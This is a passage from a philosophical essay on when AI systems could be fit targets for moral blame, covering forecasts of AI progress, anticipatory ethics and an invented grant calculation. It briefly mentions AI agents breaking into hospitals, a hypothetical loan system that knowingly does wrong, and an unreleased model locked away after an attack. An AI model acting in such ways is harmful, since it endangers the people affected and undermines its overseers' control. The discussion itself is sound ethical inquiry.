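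Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the public and most experts had underestimated it. That is a reason to distrust slow forecasts a little, though errors over 18 months are weak evidence about 2050. Nobody has shown that AGI is near, but it would now be hard to defend a forecast of "centuries" as more than one guess among many.

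### Fast at what?

The slow-progress premise can mean that very capable systems are far off, or that systems with the capacities for responsibility are far off. Brooks moved between the two meanings. He thought AI could not threaten us for centuries because it would lack intentions, and MIRI replied that it could be dangerous without them. In 2012, for example, faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes, without any malice. MIRI's reply is a good one about danger, but because it separates ability from intention, growing ability cannot show that Brooks was wrong about intention.

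A sceptic can therefore accept all of METR's measurements and still think that a blameworthy machine is centuries away. If Véliz is right that a moral agent must be able to feel, a blameworthy machine would have to feel, and a longer time horizon is no evidence that a machine does. If Semler is right that a moral agent need not feel, progress matters more, but only progress in recognising moral reasons and acting on them.

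Progress of that kind may be slower. Training models by reward is easiest when a program can check the answer, as it often can in mathematics and coding, but no program can check whether a bank owes a widow an apology. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adding new tasks, some of which call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring arguments is closer than writing code to what responsibility requires, although someone can do it well and still behave badly.

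*Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015) borrows Marvin Minsky's term "suitcase words" for words like "intelligence" that people pack with many meanings. "AGI" is also a suitcase word. The panel that chose 2050 was thinking about professional work and its cost, so its forecast would not change if the machine had no conscience.

The two claims are still connected. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI in two to three years. Less than a year earlier, he had said five to ten. He thinks AI still lacks abilities such as learning continually from experience, keeping track of important information, and reasoning consistently. A loan system with these abilities could remember approving the widow's loan, learn from her complaint,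 and give the same answer however someone phrased the file. Companies want such systems because they would be more useful, so they may build much of what responsibility requires without meaning to.

### The argument without the premise

Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars assumes slow AI progress, so it isn't persuasive if progress is fast. Most of the other reasons for giving the question low priority don't depend on timing. Workers who filter disturbing material need help just as much if AGI is three years away. Fast progress strengthens the worry that companies will blame their AI systems to avoid responsibility, because more companies will have such systems.

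Fast progress changes two of the reasons for waiting. When machines that could bear moral responsibility seemed centuries away, waiting for philosophers to settle the question of free will did no harm. If a plausible candidate could appear in five years, people will have to decide how to treat it whether or not philosophers have finished. Developers who want to follow Bryson's advice not to build such machines also have less time to find out what to avoid.

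Fast progress also gives a new reason to wait. According to the Prospect essay, Nick Bostrom wanted philosophers to postpone some "eternal questions", such as consciousness, and concentrate on getting safely through the arrival of superintelligence. Lifland and colleagues think their forecast makes it urgent to pause or slow development of the most advanced AI. If a team could spend next year either preventing AI agents from breaking into hospitals or studying whether such an agent would deserve blame, it should work on prevention.

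Few philosophers of responsibility face that choice, because most of them could not secure a hospital's computers. Bostrom also hoped that more capable successors might answer the postponed questions. But these successors might be the machines whose responsibility is in doubt, and we do not normally let defendants decide whether they are fit to stand trial.

### An invented grant

A made-up example shows how the priority changes with the forecast for AI progress. Suppose a charity has £2 million and must choose between two proposals that would each cost that much. The first is to audit banks' loan software, which would certainly save customers £10 million. The second is to pay philosophers, lawyers and engineers to work out how to tell whether a machine is an appropriate target for blame, and what courts should do if one is.

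The second project pays off only if a plausible candidate for moral responsibility appears within ten years, meaning a system whose responsibility informed people would seriously disagree about. If one appears, being prepared will prevent £40 million of harm, for example from scapegoating engineers or failing to hold companies responsible. These figures are all hypothetical.

If the chance of a candidate is 2%, the expected benefit is 2% of £40 million, or £0.8 million, and the project isn't worth its cost, even for a charity with money to spare. If the chance is 30%, the expected benefit is £12 million, and the project ranks above the audit. The project breaks even at 5% and overtakes the audit at 25%.

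The charity might get these percentages by multiplying the chance that a highly capable system appears within ten years by the chance that such a system would be a plausible candidate.

| View | Highly capable system within ten years | Such a system is a plausible candidate | Chance of a candidate | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress, candidate unlikely | 10% | 20% | 2% | £0.8 million |
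| Fast progress, candidate unlikely | 60% | 20% | 12% | £4.8 million |
| Fast progress, candidate as likely as not | 60% | 50% | 30% | £12 million |

Someone who changes their mind only about how fast AI will progress moves from the first row to the second. They should now think the project worth funding, but still fund the audit first. To fund the project first, they would also have to change their mind about what capable systems will be like.

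The example assumes that the charity must start now to get any benefit. If it could wait until a candidate appeared and still get half the benefit, starting early would add only £6 million even at 30%, and the audit would come first again. But the debate has moved slowly so far, so a late start would probably bring less than half the benefit.

### As far as the horizon

The charity might also doubt that anyone can do useful ethics about machines that don't exist. Anticipatory ethics is the attempt to identify a technology's moral problems early enough to influence its design. The philosopher Seth Lazar defends it in *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

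Some objections to discussing the ethics of very powerful AI are moral. Ethicists who discuss it have to suppose that it might be coming, which can make them sound like salesmen for AI companies. A company might welcome a public debate about whether its software is sophisticated enough to feel guilty. Critics also say that these ethicists neglect people whom AI is harming now, or think so much about the worst outcomes that they have no advice for a world that survives but changes a great deal.

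Other objections are that people are bad at predicting the future and that they tend to infer what a technology will do to society from the technology alone. Lazar mentions two warnings that turned out to be too simple: that the internet would inevitably trap people in filter bubbles, and that synthetic content would destroy democratic institutions by itself.

Lazar answers that ethicists should predict less. They can instead ask what hazards and opportunities would arise if today's systems gained certain abilities while the institutions around them stayed roughly the same. He calls the limit of this method the technological horizon. The possible worlds within it are those we can understand reasonably well from what we know about present AI and society.

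A coding agent that remembers a year's work and can tell its own mistakes from another program's would be a modest extension of today's agents, so we can think about it now. We can already ask who should have access to its memories after an accident, and whether managers would start using it to avoid blame. A society of machines that split, merge and blame one another is harder to think about.

Lazar suspects that even AI able to transform nearly every part of society is within the horizon, because it will probably resemble current systems and come from the same companies. He accepts that experts disagree. He thinks philosophers can at least work out in advance which of their theories would fail. For example, many theories assume that all persons have roughly equal abilities, which would be false if some persons were software.

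He also says that such conditional claims cannot plausibly add to hype, which seems too confident. In 2007 Alfred Nordmann complained that writers on the ethics of nanotechnology began with an "if" and soon treated it as settled, and headline writers can drop the "if" altogether.

Lazar's main example of a successful warning concerns discrimination by algorithms. Researchers showed early on that careless machine learning would disadvantage minorities, and he thinks the harm has been smaller than they might have feared because people acted on the warning. He may be right, but we would see the same result if the researchers had overestimated the danger.

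According to Lazar, looking ahead is most worthwhile when progress is rapid, discoveries may reach the public quickly, outcomes could be very good or very bad, and there are ways to influence them. Machine responsibility meets the third condition least well, because mistakes about blame rarely cause disasters. It meets the fourth well because developers decide whether a system keeps its memories, whether investigators can find out what it treated as a reason, and what it learns to say about its own mistakes.

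### Ten thousand disputed loans

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma about when to use such influence. A new technology is easy to change, but people do not yet know which of its effects they will want to change. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

A bank installing its first AI loan officers might decide not to have them record which facts they weighed, even though this would be easy, because nobody has complained yet and keeping records costs money. After ten thousand disputed loans, the bank would know exactly which records it needed, but by then a thousand branches would rely on a system that never kept them.

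Fast progress makes the dilemma worse because it shortens the time between knowing too little to act and being too late to act. A law that takes three years to pass may regulate systems that nobody uses any more. Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse. The bank can stop keeping records at any time, but it can't recover records it never made. Making AI systems legal persons would be much harder to undo, because companies would soon arrange their contracts and debts around the new law.

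### Too early and too late

If people call machines responsible too early, the widow may get a fluent apology from something that cannot mean it, while the manager who bought the system feels less need to explain himself. California's AB 316 bars companies from using a machine's autonomy as a defence in court, but the manager may still feel that the loan was not his fault. His staff may also check decisions less carefully once they think of them as the machine's.

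Waiting too long causes different harms. Suppose that in 2035 a loan system understands why it is wrong to lend to a bullied widow, and does it anyway. If everyone treats the system as a faulty tool, they will look for a human to blame, and an engineer who took every reasonable precaution may lose her job. A system that refused the loan for the right reason would get no praise, and the bank might retrain it to approve such loans.

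How much harm it does to recognize a machine's responsibility too late depends partly on whether a machine could be a moral agent without being a moral patient. If it could, refusing to call it responsible would not wrong it, and the harm would fall on people like the engineer and the next widow. If every moral agent is also a moral patient, the bank might wrong a thousand copies of the system in one night.

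Let *p* be the chance that a machine is a fit target for blame, and suppose that wrongly blaming it does four times as much harm as wrongly excusing it. Blaming it then has an expected harm of 4(1 − *p*), and excusing it has an expected harm of *p*. These are equal when *p* is 0.8, so we should blame the machine only if we are more than 80% sure that it is a fit target. If wrongly excusing it were four times as harmful as wrongly blaming it, the threshold would be 20%. This calculation can guide how we act under uncertainty, but resentment would still be inaccurate if the machine turned out to have had no ill will.

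The threshold should also depend on what the blame leads to. Asking a loan system to justify its decision does little harm even if it has no real reasons to give, so we could do that on a small chance that it is responsible. We should be nearly certain that it is before deleting every copy as a punishment. If the bank has to compensate the widow in any case, she does not lose money while others debate whether the system is responsible.

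When a company is unsure about a system that has done serious harm, it can lock the system away without deleting it, as OpenAI said it did with the unreleased model in the Hugging Face attack. If people later decide that the system was to blame, or that they wronged it, the system will still exist for them to blame or apologise to.
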